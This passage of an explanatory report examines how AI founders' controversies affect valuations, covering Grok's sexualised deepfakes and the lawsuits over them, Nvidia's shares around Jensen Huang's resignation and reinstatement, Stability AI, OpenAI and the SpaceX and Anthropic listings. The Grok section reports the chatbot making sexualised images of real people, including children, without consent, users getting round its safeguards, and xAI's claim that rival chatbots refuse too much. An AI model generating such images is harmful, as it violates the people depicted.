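xAI first restricted image generation on X to paying users. Virginia's lawsuit says this "simply made that generation profitable". On 14 January X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothes, but the lawsuit says that users could still do so in the separate Grok app and website.

In February, Grok made sexualised images even when users said that the people shown had not consented, and NBC News found new examples in April, according to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post (2026). Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician were still accessible on Grok's website in June.

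By November the company had stopped joking. It said that it screens every prompt before making an image and every image afterwards, and that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways round its protections. Moon (2026) reports in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* that the company had sued a man in July, alleging that he had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children.

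### Investigations, lawsuits and blocked markets

Most of the official action concerns the images. The table gives the main cases, with the latest date for which their status is known.

| Place | Action | Position |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms | No decision by 3 December 2026 |
| Ireland | Inquiry into the use of personal data, including children's | Open in June 2026 |
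| France | Criminal investigation of X, including possible complicity in distributing child abuse material | Open in April 2026, when Musk ignored a summons |
| Britain, Canada, Brazil | Official investigations | Open in April 2026 |
| California | Investigation, and a demand that xAI stop the images | Open in April 2026 |
| Virginia and Oregon | State lawsuits under consumer protection law | Filed on 23 November 2026 |
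| Baltimore | City lawsuit under consumer protection law | Filed in March 2026 and contested by SpaceX |
| US federal court in California | Two proposed class actions | Filed in January and March 2026 and contested by SpaceX |
| Malaysia and Indonesia | Blocked Grok in January 2026 | Access restored within about a month |

The influencer Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk, also sued xAI over sexual images of her, according to Law360's *Gibson Dunn Sullivan Cromwell Lead SpaceX XAI Merger* (2026). xAI countersued, arguing that its terms of service required her to bring the case in Texas.

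The two state lawsuits accuse Musk's companies of misleading customers about Grok's safeguards. That allegation is closer to the lack of candour that investors punish in other industries than to a scandal over taste. Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation, plus any profits the companies made from them.

In Europe, the dispute is partly about X's risk reporting. The law requires large platforms to identify and reduce the risks of their services, but Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. In one of them, X rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". The EU's €120 million fine against X, xAI and Musk in December 2025 concerned X's blue ticks, its advertising records and researchers' access to data, not Grok. The companies and Musk are challenging the fine in court.

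French prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to increase X's value, according to a Le Monde report that Vergnolle cites. X has called the French investigation politically motivated.

### What SpaceX set aside

SpaceX told investors in its prospectus that "Spicy" mode and "Unhinged" mode, a voice setting for harsher replies, carried "heightened risks". The risks it listed included lawsuits, a backlash from users or advertisers, restrictions in some countries, and the removal of its apps from Apple's or Google's stores.

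The prospectus records $530 million for probable litigation losses at the end of 2025. That sum covers every case that SpaceX expected to lose and whose cost it could estimate, although Clubic attributes all of it to Grok. Those cases could include a patent verdict against Twitter, worth $172 million with interest, and the €120 million EU fine. If SpaceX had reserved the full amount for both, they would make up more than half the total. The first image lawsuits in the prospectus date from January 2026.

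By August the reserve was $354 million, according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026). The cases in that filing included privacy and patent disputes as well as claims over Grok's images, according to Swift's *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* (2026). The legal cost of the images is therefore unknown, and the reserve predates Virginia's and Oregon's lawsuits.

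SpaceX can easily afford the sum. Its AI division brought in $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice its revenue for the whole of 2025. But this growth is little evidence of demand for Grok, because leases of computing power and the purchase of Cursor contributed to it (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*).

### The case for fewer restrictions

The US government kept buying from xAI despite Grok's scandals, though Musk's ties to the administration may have helped. Six days after Grok praised Hitler, the Pentagon awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million, alongside similar ones for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In January 2026, while Malaysia and Indonesia were blocking Grok, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said it would run on the Pentagon's networks.

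xAI's argument for looser limits is that other chatbots refuse too much. It marketed Grok from the start as willing to answer questions that rivals reject, and SpaceX's prospectus describes the less restrained modes as giving users more flexibility and control. Many adults would agree, and Musk's comparison with R-rated films is reasonable for invented characters. It does not work for photographs of real people, because film actors have agreed to appear.

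The company is also willing to be strict about some things. Deutscher (2026) reports in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* that Grok 4.7, which the company released in September 2026, set records on tests of how well a model blocks malicious requests about biology and hacking. Those tests do not cover images.

### Musk's reputation or the product?

Most of the damage from government action would probably have happened under any chief executive, because regulators would investigate any widely used chatbot that made images undressing children. Google had a milder problem in 2024, even though its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was little known for his politics. It had to suspend its Gemini chatbot's images of people after the chatbot drew Nazi-era German soldiers as people of various races.

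Malaysia and Indonesia provide a better test of whether governments were punishing Musk. Both restored access to Grok after xAI promised safeguards, even though Musk's reputation had not changed, which suggests they were not punishing him.

Users do not seem to have left in large numbers either. Vergnolle cites an estimate of 83.5 million monthly users in the last quarter of 2025, and SpaceX reported about 117 million people using Grok's features in March 2026. The figures come from different sources and may count different things, so they can't establish growth, but they show no sign of a collapse. Businesses were also buying more from xAI by October.

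Researchers could measure the effect of Musk's reputation directly by showing buyers identical answers, some labelled as Grok's and some with no name, and comparing what they would pay. Any difference would come from the name. To understand how officials react, it would help to see whether Republican attorneys general join the two Democrats who have sued. Internal documents that emerge in those lawsuits may show who chose Grok's limits and whether staff had warned against them.

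Even good evidence might not fully separate reactions to the founder from reactions to the product. Musk's opinions are a reasonable guide to how Grok might answer a political question, whereas a carmaker's politics are no guide to the quality of its brakes. Musk's jokes about the images also gave customers some indication of how seriously the company took safeguards. A school or bank that avoids Grok because of Musk's posts may therefore be making a judgement about the product.

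## What did investors do when Nvidia lost and regained Jensen Huang?

Investors sold Nvidia's shares when reports about Jensen Huang's private life came out in November 2026, sold more when he resigned, and pushed the price up by almost a third in one day when he returned. In Grok's scandals, people were reacting to both Musk and the product, but Nvidia's chips were the same throughout. The reports, the resignation and the return also came on different days, so the reaction to each can be estimated.

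### What the reports alleged

On Sunday 8 November, Nvidia said that it was investigating reports that Huang had been the "target of a foreign intelligence effort". *Internal probe into CEO Jensen Huang and 'foreign intelligence'* (Chapman, 2026) cites The New York Times' report that US intelligence agencies had determined that a business executive with whom Huang had been intimate was gathering information for China. *Nvidia spy drama sparks second stock market shock in a week* (Rahman, 2026) reports that she had a senior job at a Singapore data-centre company that was one of Nvidia's biggest customers in Southeast Asia. The affair was a business matter as well as a private one because of her job and because the United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China.

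Huang admitted the affair in a message to staff and apologised. He wrote that he had "fallen short" of his responsibility to be worthy of their trust, according to Kiplinger's *Dow Adds 1,104 Points Even as Nvidia Stock Sinks*. He disputes that the woman is a Chinese asset, PBS News reports in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). China's foreign ministry called the allegations smears, and Nvidia's board said it had no reason to believe that national security or company secrets had been compromised. Reports of other extramarital relationships came out before he resigned on 12 November.

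### Nvidia's share price in November

The table compares Nvidia with two US share indexes: the S&P 500, which covers large companies, and the Nasdaq Composite, which has more technology companies. Prices marked "about" are calculated from published percentage changes.

| Date | News | Nvidia's closing price | Nvidia | S&P 500 | Nasdaq |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 November | Last trading day before the investigation | $186.64 | | | |
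| 9 November | First trading day after the announcement | about $179 | −4.3% | +2.3% | +2.7% |
| 10 November | Investigation under way | about $169 | −5.5% | −0.4% | −0.7% |
| 11 November | Last day before the resignation | about $174 | +2.9% | +1.3% | +1.6% |
| 12 November | Huang resigns | $166.19 | −4.3% | −0.4% | −0.4% |
| 17 November | Chairman rules out a return, after trading closes | about $155 | −0.4% | −1.0% | −0.7% |
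| 19 November | Two trading days after the call | about $146 | −6% over two days | −2.2% over two days | −1.8% over two days |
| 20 November | Reports that a regulator is examining Nvidia's accounts | about $126 | −14.0% | −3.7% | −5.3% |
| 23 November | Nvidia reinstates Huang | $165.05 | +31.5% | +4.7% | +6.5% |

AI shares had been falling before the reports. Associated Press' *US stocks rally and recover most of last week's losses* (2026) attributes the previous week's losses to fears that Democratic gains in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction. On 9 November most of those shares recovered, but Nvidia did not. A broad index of chip shares fell only slightly the next day, according to the Chinese market report 中国基金报's *英伟达，继续大跌* (2026), so the selling was mostly specific to Nvidia.

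On the day Huang resigned, Nvidia's shares fell as much as 14% at the open but recovered most of that by the close, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as Nvidia CEO exit rattles AI trade* (2026). The company named its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, as interim chief executive. Shares in two rival chipmakers, AMD and Broadcom, rose more than 5% as investors looked for companies that might benefit.

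The earnings call on 17 November is the hardest event to interpret because it brought good and bad news together. Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, well above the roughly $109 billion Wall Street expected, and the chairman, Harvey Jones, told investors that the board did not intend to bring Huang back. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as Nvidia's post-earnings rally fizzles* (2026) reports that the shares rose in evening trading, then lost the gain the next day. Disappointment about Huang would explain the reversal, but so would the Federal Reserve minutes published that day, which made an interest rate rise in December look more likely.

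The shares lost some of their gain from 23 November. Choe (2026), in *Drops for Nvidia, Anthropic and other AI stocks drag the U.S. market*, reports that the surge in AI shares "quickly fizzled" the next day.

### An event study of Huang's return

Nvidia's abnormal return on 23 November is the part of its rise that was not due to the market's movement. Its size depends on how sensitive Nvidia's shares are to the market. Chip shares tend to swing more than the market, so Nvidia's probably move between 1% and 2% for each 1% move in the market. The calculation below uses the Nasdaq as the market and leaves out Nvidia's usual daily return, which is too small to matter here.

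With a sensitivity of 1: 31.48% − (1 × 6.51%) = 24.97%

With a sensitivity of 2: 31.48% − (2 × 6.51%) = 18.46%

Nvidia was worth about $3 trillion before the announcement, so these abnormal returns come to roughly $750 billion and $550 billion. Neither is plausibly due to chance. Even if Nvidia's unexplained movement was typically 4% a day in such a turbulent month, the smaller return is more than four times that.

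However, the Nasdaq includes Nvidia, so part of the 6.51% is Nvidia's own rise. Associated Press' *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative* (2026) explains that AI companies are so large that they have an outsized effect on the direction of the market. Suppose, for illustration, that Nvidia made up 10% of the index by value. The other companies' average rise would then be:

(6.51% − 0.10 × 31.48%) ÷ 0.90 = 3.74%

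With a sensitivity of 1, the abnormal return would be 27.7% instead of 25.0%.

Huang's return also lifted other companies' shares, so removing Nvidia from the index only partly solves the problem. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks surge as Nvidia's Huang reinstatement reignites AI trade* (2026) reports that the memory-chip maker Micron rose by around 19% and CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia's chips, by 22%. Event studies subtract the market's movement on the assumption that it would have happened anyway, but Huang caused some of it, so subtracting it hides part of his effect.

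### The cost of the conduct and the cost of losing him

The same calculation for the earlier events helps separate investors' reaction to what Huang did from their reaction to his departure. The first row combines three days because the news about him was still developing.

| Period | Nvidia | Nasdaq | Abnormal return, sensitivity of 1 | Abnormal return, sensitivity of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 11 November, after the reports | −6.92% | +3.61% | −10.53% | −14.14% |
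| 12 November, resignation | −4.34% | −0.39% | −3.95% | −3.56% |
| 23 November, return | +31.48% | +6.51% | +24.97% | +18.46% |

The reports seem to have cost shareholders far more than the resignation did. The loss was at least two and a half times the average loss of 4.1% that Walkling, Cline and Yore found when a chief executive was accused of personal misbehaviour. An affair with an alleged foreign agent is more serious for a chipmaker than an ordinary affair. Dan Ives, an analyst quoted by Chapman, expected it to increase regulators' scrutiny of Nvidia's dealings with China.

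But some investors must have sold on 9 November because they thought Huang might have to go. Ives put the chance of that at "small" while calling him "not replaceable". Let C be the loss from the conduct itself, D the loss if Huang left, and p the chance of his leaving that investors had already allowed for by 11 November. Then:

fall after the reports = C + p × D

fall on the resignation = (1 − p) × D

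If p was 10%, the 3.95% fall after the resignation implies that D was about 4.4%. Fear of losing Huang would then explain less than half a percentage point of the earlier fall, and the conduct about 10 points. If p was 50%, D was 7.9%, and the conduct would explain 6.6 points. Further reports came out after Ives wrote, so p may have risen quickly.

The rise on 23 November suggests a much larger D, of perhaps 20%. If so, investors must already have been about 80% sure by 11 November that Huang would leave, and the fear of losing him would account for 16 points of the earlier fall. With a sensitivity of 1, that is more than the whole fall, so investors must have seen the conduct itself as good news, which makes no sense. With a sensitivity of 2, the numbers fit, but only if investors cared only about whether Huang would stay.

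If investors had cared only about keeping Huang, Nvidia should have recovered all that it had lost relative to the market since the reports once he returned. On 23 November, after his return, it closed 11.6% below its price of 6 November, while the Nasdaq was only 2.0% lower. Compared with 11 November, the day before the resignation, Nvidia was down 5.0% and the Nasdaq 5.4%. So Nvidia had recovered what it lost relative to the market after the resignation, but was still 8% to 10% below the level implied by its price before the reports.

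That gap, around $350 billion to $450 billion, is the best available estimate of what Huang's conduct cost shareholders, but it is rough. It includes the effects of the investigations that followed the scandal and of any remaining chance that he would have to leave again, while the strong results of 17 November should have narrowed it. Extending the comparison past 23 November would also change the estimate somewhat, since Nvidia's shares fell the next day.

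### Is Huang worth $1 trillion?

Hong (2026), in *Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang*, noted that Nvidia's value rose from roughly $3 trillion to $4 trillion after the company announced his return. His resignation on 12 November had cost shareholders about $180 billion that day. Because the rise was so much larger than the loss, either investors expected when he resigned that he would be back, or much of the later rise had other causes.

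Investors may well have hoped that Huang would return. By the weekend of 14 November he had reportedly discussed a return with confidants, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks tank as AI sell-off deepens ahead of Nvidia earnings* (2026). The board then denied considering this, and the shares kept falling. Some of Huang's value may therefore have left the price gradually over the following week. But at least three other factors could explain part of the rise.

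Nvidia's shares had probably fallen too far. They dropped 14% on 20 November after reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission was examining the company's accounting, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026). Just over half of the gain on 23 November was enough to take them from about $126 back to $146, their price the day before the drop. Nobody had announced an end to the inquiry, so either investors had overreacted on 20 November or they took Huang's return as reassurance about the accounts. The second explanation is reasonable because a chief executive's sudden exit just before an accounting inquiry can look like a sign of something worse. His return would then have been evidence about Nvidia's honesty, regardless of his skill as a manager.

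Investors may also have been relieved that the uncertainty was over. Glen Smith of GDS Wealth Management told Xinhua that the decision removed "a key level of uncertainty" from AI shares. Until then, Nvidia had an interim chief executive and had hired a search firm to find a permanent one, which can take months. Appointing a respected outsider would also have ended the uncertainty, though it is hard to imagine that adding anything like $1 trillion.

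Of the possible explanations, government support has the least to do with Huang's abilities. Investors learned from the announcement that senior US officials had reassured the board about national security and that the president wanted Huang in the job. Nvidia needs export licences from the same government, so a shareholder who had feared a crackdown on its Asian sales would have had reason to buy shares no matter who was running the company, as long as the president supported that person.

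Measuring the whole period of Huang's absence avoids relying on a single day. Between 11 and 20 November, Nvidia fell 27.7% and the Nasdaq fell 11.2%. If Nvidia normally moves as much as the Nasdaq, its abnormal loss was 16.5%, or roughly $700 billion. If it normally moves twice as much, the abnormal loss was 5.3%, or roughly $220 billion. The accounting reports probably make these figures too high, and the strong results make them too low. Huang is therefore probably worth hundreds of billions of dollars to Nvidia's shareholders, but less than $1 trillion.

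Even the low end is unusual, since share prices hardly moved in the cases Larcker and Tayan studied when a board dismissed its chief executive. Nvidia's investors seem to have believed that Huang matters more than most chief executives do, perhaps because he has run the company since he co-founded it in 1993 and its customers are also its investment partners.

### The board, the president and the Senate

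Nvidia's directors unanimously accepted Huang's resignation and unanimously reinstated him 11 days later. Huang owns only a few per cent of the company and his shares carry no extra votes, so he could not have forced them to do either. *Nvidia Stock Surges Over 32% on Jensen Huang's Reinstatement as CEO* (Manfredi, 2026) quotes the directors as saying they were "satisfied with respect to Mr. Huang's candor and ability to lead NVIDIA". They also said that his return posed "no national security risk", after input from senior levels of the US government.

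In a statement that Hong quotes, Jeremy Roberts of the advisory firm Infotech argued that the board was in effect tolerating a leader "who misleads them", and asked what would happen if Huang had not disclosed everything. The directors have not published what Huang told them, so outsiders cannot judge whether Roberts is right.

President Trump had publicly urged the board to rehire Huang, and afterwards told CNBC that he had persuaded it to. Xinhua's *Huang's Nvidia return lifts markets, raises governance concerns* (2026) reports that he cited the attorney general as confirming that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang. He also made the stronger claim that a government investigation had exonerated Huang. A lack of evidence of a crime does not show that no foreign agent approached Huang, or that he was honest with his directors.

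Trump asked for Huang's return, Musk backed Huang publicly, and more than 180,000 people signed a petition to bring him back. Steve Sosnick, chief strategist at the brokerage Interactive Brokers, said it was impossible to determine how much influence the government had compared with shareholders, but that Huang appeared to be "too big to be fired". The fall in the share price alone put heavy pressure on the directors. By 20 November, Nvidia was worth about $1.2 trillion less than on the day before Huang resigned.

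Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, called the decision "reckless". She said that Huang, Nvidia's executives and its board still owed Congress explanations about compliance with export controls. She also asked the administration to name the officials who had advised the board and to say what they had told it. That request is fair because the board's assurance about national security rests partly on information that nobody outside has seen.

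Huang testified at a Senate hearing on 3 December. He apologised for falling short of the company's standards and said he now believes people are smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, according to PBS News. He also said Nvidia had complied with export controls. Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. That supports Huang, although the department answers to a president who had campaigned for Huang's return.

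Several inquiries were still open when Huang returned. Hong lists investigations by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the FBI, California's attorney general and congressional committees. Lawmakers at the hearing signalled that theirs would continue. Nvidia has set up a committee on national security and export controls and is looking for a chief compliance officer. Its independent directors have said they will complete their own investigation of Huang, although the board has already reinstated him.

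## Do investors pay less for AI companies with controversial founders?

Investors in the largest AI companies do not seem to have demanded a lower price because of a controversial founder. The clearest case of investors turning against a founder is Stability AI, a much smaller company that had little revenue and kept needing new money. Nvidia's shares traded publicly throughout Huang's scandal, but most AI companies were private when people first questioned their leaders. The evidence for those companies comes from funding rounds, in which a few investors agree on a value for the whole company, and from the share price when a company later goes public.

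### Stability AI

Emad Mostaque, a former hedge fund manager, founded Stability AI, which released the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022 and let anyone use it for free. Mathews and Garfinkle (2024), in *Inside the $1 billion love affair between Stability AI's 'complicated' founder*, report that smaller investors had recently valued the company at $100 million. In September 2022, Coatue, a New York hedge fund, and Lightspeed Venture Partners, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, led a $101 million round that valued it at $1 billion. Coatue had first emailed Mostaque about a month earlier.

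In December 2022 Mostaque disappeared for a time, and employees had to deal with investors who wanted to speak to him. He told Mathews and Garfinkle that he takes a few days "off the grid" each quarter. By the end of January 2023, Coatue's representative on the board had told the company it should hire a new chief executive.

In June 2023 Forbes reported claims that Mostaque had exaggerated his credentials, Stability's partnerships and what its technology could do, all of which he denied. Lightspeed then told the company's leaders that it was surprised by their cash position and that some recent figures did not match earlier discussions. In October Coatue gave up its board seat, called on Mostaque to resign and urged a sale of the company. It also asked what Stability had paid him, his wife and two other executives. Mostaque answered that the board had always approved such payments.

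Mostaque could ignore Coatue's letter because he held most of the votes, but he could not force anyone to invest. Stability had already sought another large funding round, at a valuation that Bloomberg put at about $4 billion, and the investors it met did not commit. Mostaque disputes that there were formal valuation talks. The chipmaker Intel and the server maker Supermicro invested around the end of 2023, but executives and researchers were leaving, and rivals had released better image generators. Mostaque resigned in March 2024, saying there were "better CEOs than me to scale a business".

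Stability would have been in trouble under any founder. Forbes reported that the company had expected to spend about $153 million in 2023 and take in $11 million. It gave its best models away and lacked a backer like Microsoft, which was paying for much of OpenAI's computing. Coatue's doubts also began months before the Forbes article, when Stability still had plenty of cash.

OpenAI and Anthropic also spent far more than they earned in 2023, yet they raised billions of dollars. Investors in a company with little revenue rely on forecasts, which usually come from the founder. Once Lightspeed found that Stability's figures did not match, a new investor had little else to rely on. Stability was fragile because it spent far more than it earned, and doubts about Mostaque's claims probably made it much harder to raise the money it needed to survive.

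The investment that followed Mostaque's departure supports this view. Coatue and Lightspeed, which had wanted him out, invested again in June 2024 under a new chief executive, Prem Akkaraju, alongside the technology investor Sean Parker and others. However, suppliers reportedly forgave about $100 million of Stability's debts at around the same time, so the investors were also buying into a company that owed less. Stability has since worked with advertising, music and games companies, but it is no longer among the leading AI developers.

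### OpenAI and Sam Altman's candour

OpenAI is a good test of whether a lack of candour costs a company money, because its own directors accused Altman of it. The table gives investors' valuations of OpenAI before and after the directors dismissed him. The last valuation comes from Slashdot's *Anthropic Files to Go Public* (2026).

| Date | Valuation | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | about $29 billion | Share sale |
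| November 2023 | $86 billion | Planned sale of employees' shares, before the dismissal |
| February 2024 | at least $80 billion | The same sale, completed after Altman's return |
| October 2024 | $157 billion | Funding round |
| March 2025 | $300 billion | Funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank |
| October 2025 | $500 billion | Sale of employees' shares |
| Late March 2026 | $852 billion | Funding round |

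The second and third rows give the closest comparison. Reports put the final price at $80 billion or more, so buyers may have got a discount of up to about 7%, or none. They were buying into a company that Altman was running again. Several investors had pressed for his return, and nearly all the staff had threatened to leave without him, so the price does not show what OpenAI would have been worth under someone else.

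Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had voted for the dismissal, testified in October 2025 that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. He said that much of his material came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and that he had not checked it with others. Altman had apologised in 2024 for his handling of a dispute with one of the directors, and the company's outside lawyers had found no reason for his removal. The transcript of Sutskever's testimony became public that autumn, and the next funding round valued OpenAI 70% higher than the previous share sale.

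This seems to contradict the expectation that lack of candour is the most damaging kind of conduct, but Altman had allegedly misled the directors, not investors. The directors who dismissed him ran a nonprofit, and their duty was to its mission rather than to shareholders. An investor who wanted OpenAI to grow quickly might not have minded a chief executive who got round a cautious board. At Stability, by contrast, an investor had relied on the disputed figures. The British study of financial penalties found a similar difference between companies that had harmed their own customers or investors and those that had harmed outsiders.

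Investors also paid more per dollar of revenue for OpenAI than for Anthropic, even though Amodei had faced no such accusation. When OpenAI raised money in March 2026, it was taking in about $2 billion a month, or $24 billion a year. According to Slashdot, Anthropic announced in May that its revenue was running at $47 billion a year, and it then raised money at a valuation of $965 billion.

OpenAI: 852 ÷ 24 ≈ 36 times annual revenue

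Anthropic: 965 ÷ 47 ≈ 21 times annual revenue

The two companies count revenue differently, and investors may have expected OpenAI to catch up, so the gap doesn't measure how much they trusted either leader. Still, the gap would be hard to explain if investors were paying much less for OpenAI because of Altman.

### Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI

The feud with the most money at stake is between Altman and Musk, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018. Musk sued in 2024, alleging that Altman and Brockman had persuaded him to give about $38 million to a nonprofit and then turned it into a business that enriched them. OpenAI replied that Musk had himself wanted a for-profit company under his control, and was now trying to slow down a competitor of his company xAI. In February 2025, Musk led a group that offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI's assets, but the board rejected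 the offer.

By January 2026 Musk was asking for up to $134 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft. OpenAI wrote to its investors that month to warn them that he would make exaggerated claims before the trial. The following calculation shows how much the claim might have worried them. Suppose, with an invented probability, that investors gave Musk a 20% chance of winning the full amount and expected OpenAI to pay all of it:

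expected cost = 0.20 × $134 billion ≈ $27 billion, or about 3% of $852 billion

A 3% discount would be too small to notice in a company whose value was rising by hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The more serious threat to investors was that a court might undo the restructuring of October 2025, which had removed limits on what they could earn. They invested at a valuation of $852 billion about a month before the trial, so they must have thought a court was unlikely to do this or that it would not cost them much.

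In May 2026 a jury in Oakland, California, found that Musk had waited too long to sue, so it did not decide whether Altman had misled him. The judge accepted the finding, and Musk said he would appeal. The lawsuit still had a lasting effect on Altman's reputation because it made Sutskever's testimony public.

### Altman's reasons for waiting

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, weeks after the verdict, but Altman has since ruled out listing this year. Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, quotes him explaining that "given everything happening with safety", it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". He said OpenAI had much to do on safety and alignment, and on how the industry and governments could work together. OpenAI's growth allows it to wait, as its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said annualised revenue rose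 20% between June and July alone.

A listing would also test Altman's candour in a new way, because shareholders can sue over misleading statements, but nothing he or the company has said suggests that this influenced the decision. His comments about a future listing are unusually discouraging for shareholders. Dina reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* (2026) that when an interviewer asked what would happen if disappointing profits brought the shares down, Altman replied that they might fall "a lot". He also said that OpenAI would remain under its nonprofit and was prepared to grow more slowly than it could.

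Altman owns no OpenAI shares directly and has only a tiny indirect interest through an old investment. He now calls this a mistake and, "weirdly", a "trust-destroying thing", because he thinks people don't believe someone who seems not to care about money. Shareholders also usually like a chief executive to own shares, because he then loses money when they do.

### SpaceX's listing

SpaceX gave investors the clearest opportunity to pay less for a company because of its founder, since Musk was both controversial and impossible to remove. Of its two main share classes, the Class A shares sold to the public carried one vote each, and the Class B shares, most of which Musk held, carried ten. Before the listing he owned 42% of the company (Tully, 2026, *'It's crazy': SpaceX could set records as the least shareholder-friendly public company*) and had 85.1% of the votes (Council of Institutional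 Investors, 2026, *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering*).

Only a vote of the Class B shares can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman. The California Public Employees' Retirement System (CalPERS), a large pension fund, and the comptrollers of New York City and New York State complained in a letter to him on 13 May that he could lose his job only by voting against himself. Tully reports that they called the plan the "most management-favorable governance structure" ever brought to the US market at such a scale.

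The Council of Institutional Investors, whose member funds and other asset owners hold about $5.2 trillion, sent its own objections on 9 June, shortly before the listing. It asked for equal votes, or at least for the extra votes to expire within seven years. Class B holders can also choose 51% of the directors for as long as a single Class B share exists, so Musk could keep control even after selling most of his shares.

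Both letters objected to limits on lawsuits. SpaceX requires shareholders to take most disputes to a Texas business court or to private arbitration, and it bars class actions, in which many small shareholders sue together. A shareholder who wants to sue the directors on the company's behalf must hold at least 3% of the shares. At SpaceX's valuation of $1.77 trillion, that stake is worth about $53 billion. Ervine (2026), in *Proposed SpaceX IPO Makes 'Moonshot' Literal*, adds that Texas law protects directors and officers from liability unless they commit fraud or other deliberate wrongdoing.

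Many buyers would regard Musk's freedom as a reason to invest. Bebchuk and Kastiel, in *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance*, accept this for decisions about strategy, but give four reasons why his admirers should still pay less:

- Someone who is good at making a company more valuable may not share the gains fairly. The company's rules let Musk take business opportunities offered to SpaceX for himself.
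- He may not always be the best person for the job. He is in his fifties, and control would probably pass to his heirs or trustees, whom the prospectus does not name.
- He could sell most of his shares and keep control, which would weaken his interest in the share price.
- Nothing obliges him to give SpaceX any particular amount of time. At Tesla he spent months on the purchase of Twitter and later on DOGE.

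The last reason is the most directly about founder conduct, because Musk's political work took time that Tesla's shareholders had paid for. The first is about investors' trust, which might depend on how Musk has treated other people. The second and third would apply even to a founder whom nobody disliked.

None of these objections prevented a high price. In May, Tully reported that SpaceX was likely to raise about $80 billion at a value of around $1.5 trillion. It first raised $75 billion, and eventually $85.7 billion, at a value about 18% above $1.5 trillion. The Council of Institutional Investors had argued that better governance might make the price more attractive and stable, at the listing and later. That may be true, but nobody can observe what the shares would have fetched with equal votes. The rise from $1.5 trillion shows only that investors liked the offer more than journalists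 had expected.

The shares fell below the offer price after about a month, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*. Facebook's shares did so on their second day of trading in 2012, so the fall is weak evidence that investors had come to doubt Musk. Better evidence came in November, when investors marked down SpaceX's AI business after the midterm elections, apparently because they saw Musk's closeness to Trump as a burden.

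### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's prospectus treats its leaders' public positions as a business risk, even though they had no personal scandal. According to Nolan, the company warned that its views on AI safety could provoke a backlash and that its quarrel with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" however the court case ends. Customers might delay purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts.

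Amodei has publicly estimated the risk that AI destroys humanity, which seems likely to frighten shareholders away. Anthropic's prospectus is more restrained. In Mowshowitz's reading, the company mentions existential risk only briefly, presents most safety problems as ordinary ones and plays down how much money it would give up for safety. If he is right, Anthropic may have judged that the language that wins Amodei respect among researchers would lower its share price. Investors could still find his public remarks, however.

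On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, Altman told a New York Times conference that he did not know whether the company's approach was safe and that the race between developers called for more caution (Katz, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*). The same day, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published an open letter calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The letter, which drew more than 1,000 signatories within a week, objected that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it. Investors had reason to discount Altman's remarks because he runs a competitor. The letter was potentially more damaging because it accused Anthropic's leaders of not acting on their own warnings.

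Neither criticism had an obvious effect on the listing. Anthropic sold shares at $83 and raised $81.3 billion, more than SpaceX initially raised, and the shares opened at $111.50, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The opening price, 34% above the offer price, is the better guide to the letter's effect because most large buyers would have placed their orders before the letter came out.

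The shares then fell, as the table shows. The first close is from Stan, the second is calculated from Dina's account of the next day, the third is from Faridi's *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (2026), and the last is from EconoTimes' *Anthropic's ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026).

| Date | Closing price | Compared with the $83 offer price |
|---|---|---|
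| 19 November, first day | just over $97 | +17% |
| 23 November | about $87.50 | +5% |
| 24 November | $81.91 | −1% |
| 4 December | $91.88 | +11% |

Between the first close and 23 November, Anthropic's shares fell about 10%, while the Nasdaq index rose about 1%. Most of the fall came on 20 November, in the same sell-off that hit Nvidia, and the shares then missed the rally that followed Huang's return. This underperformance could be a delayed reaction to the criticism, but there are more ordinary explanations. Dina quotes an investor who thought the shares had started out overpriced, "like most IPOs", and an analyst who worried that a slowdown in data centre construction would hold Anthropic back. Dario and Daniela Amodei had also each sold more than $280 million of stock in the offering. Sales by founders can make buyers nervous, although these were tiny relative to the company's value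 of about $1.5 trillion. The shares' recovery by 4 December is also evidence against a lasting loss of trust.

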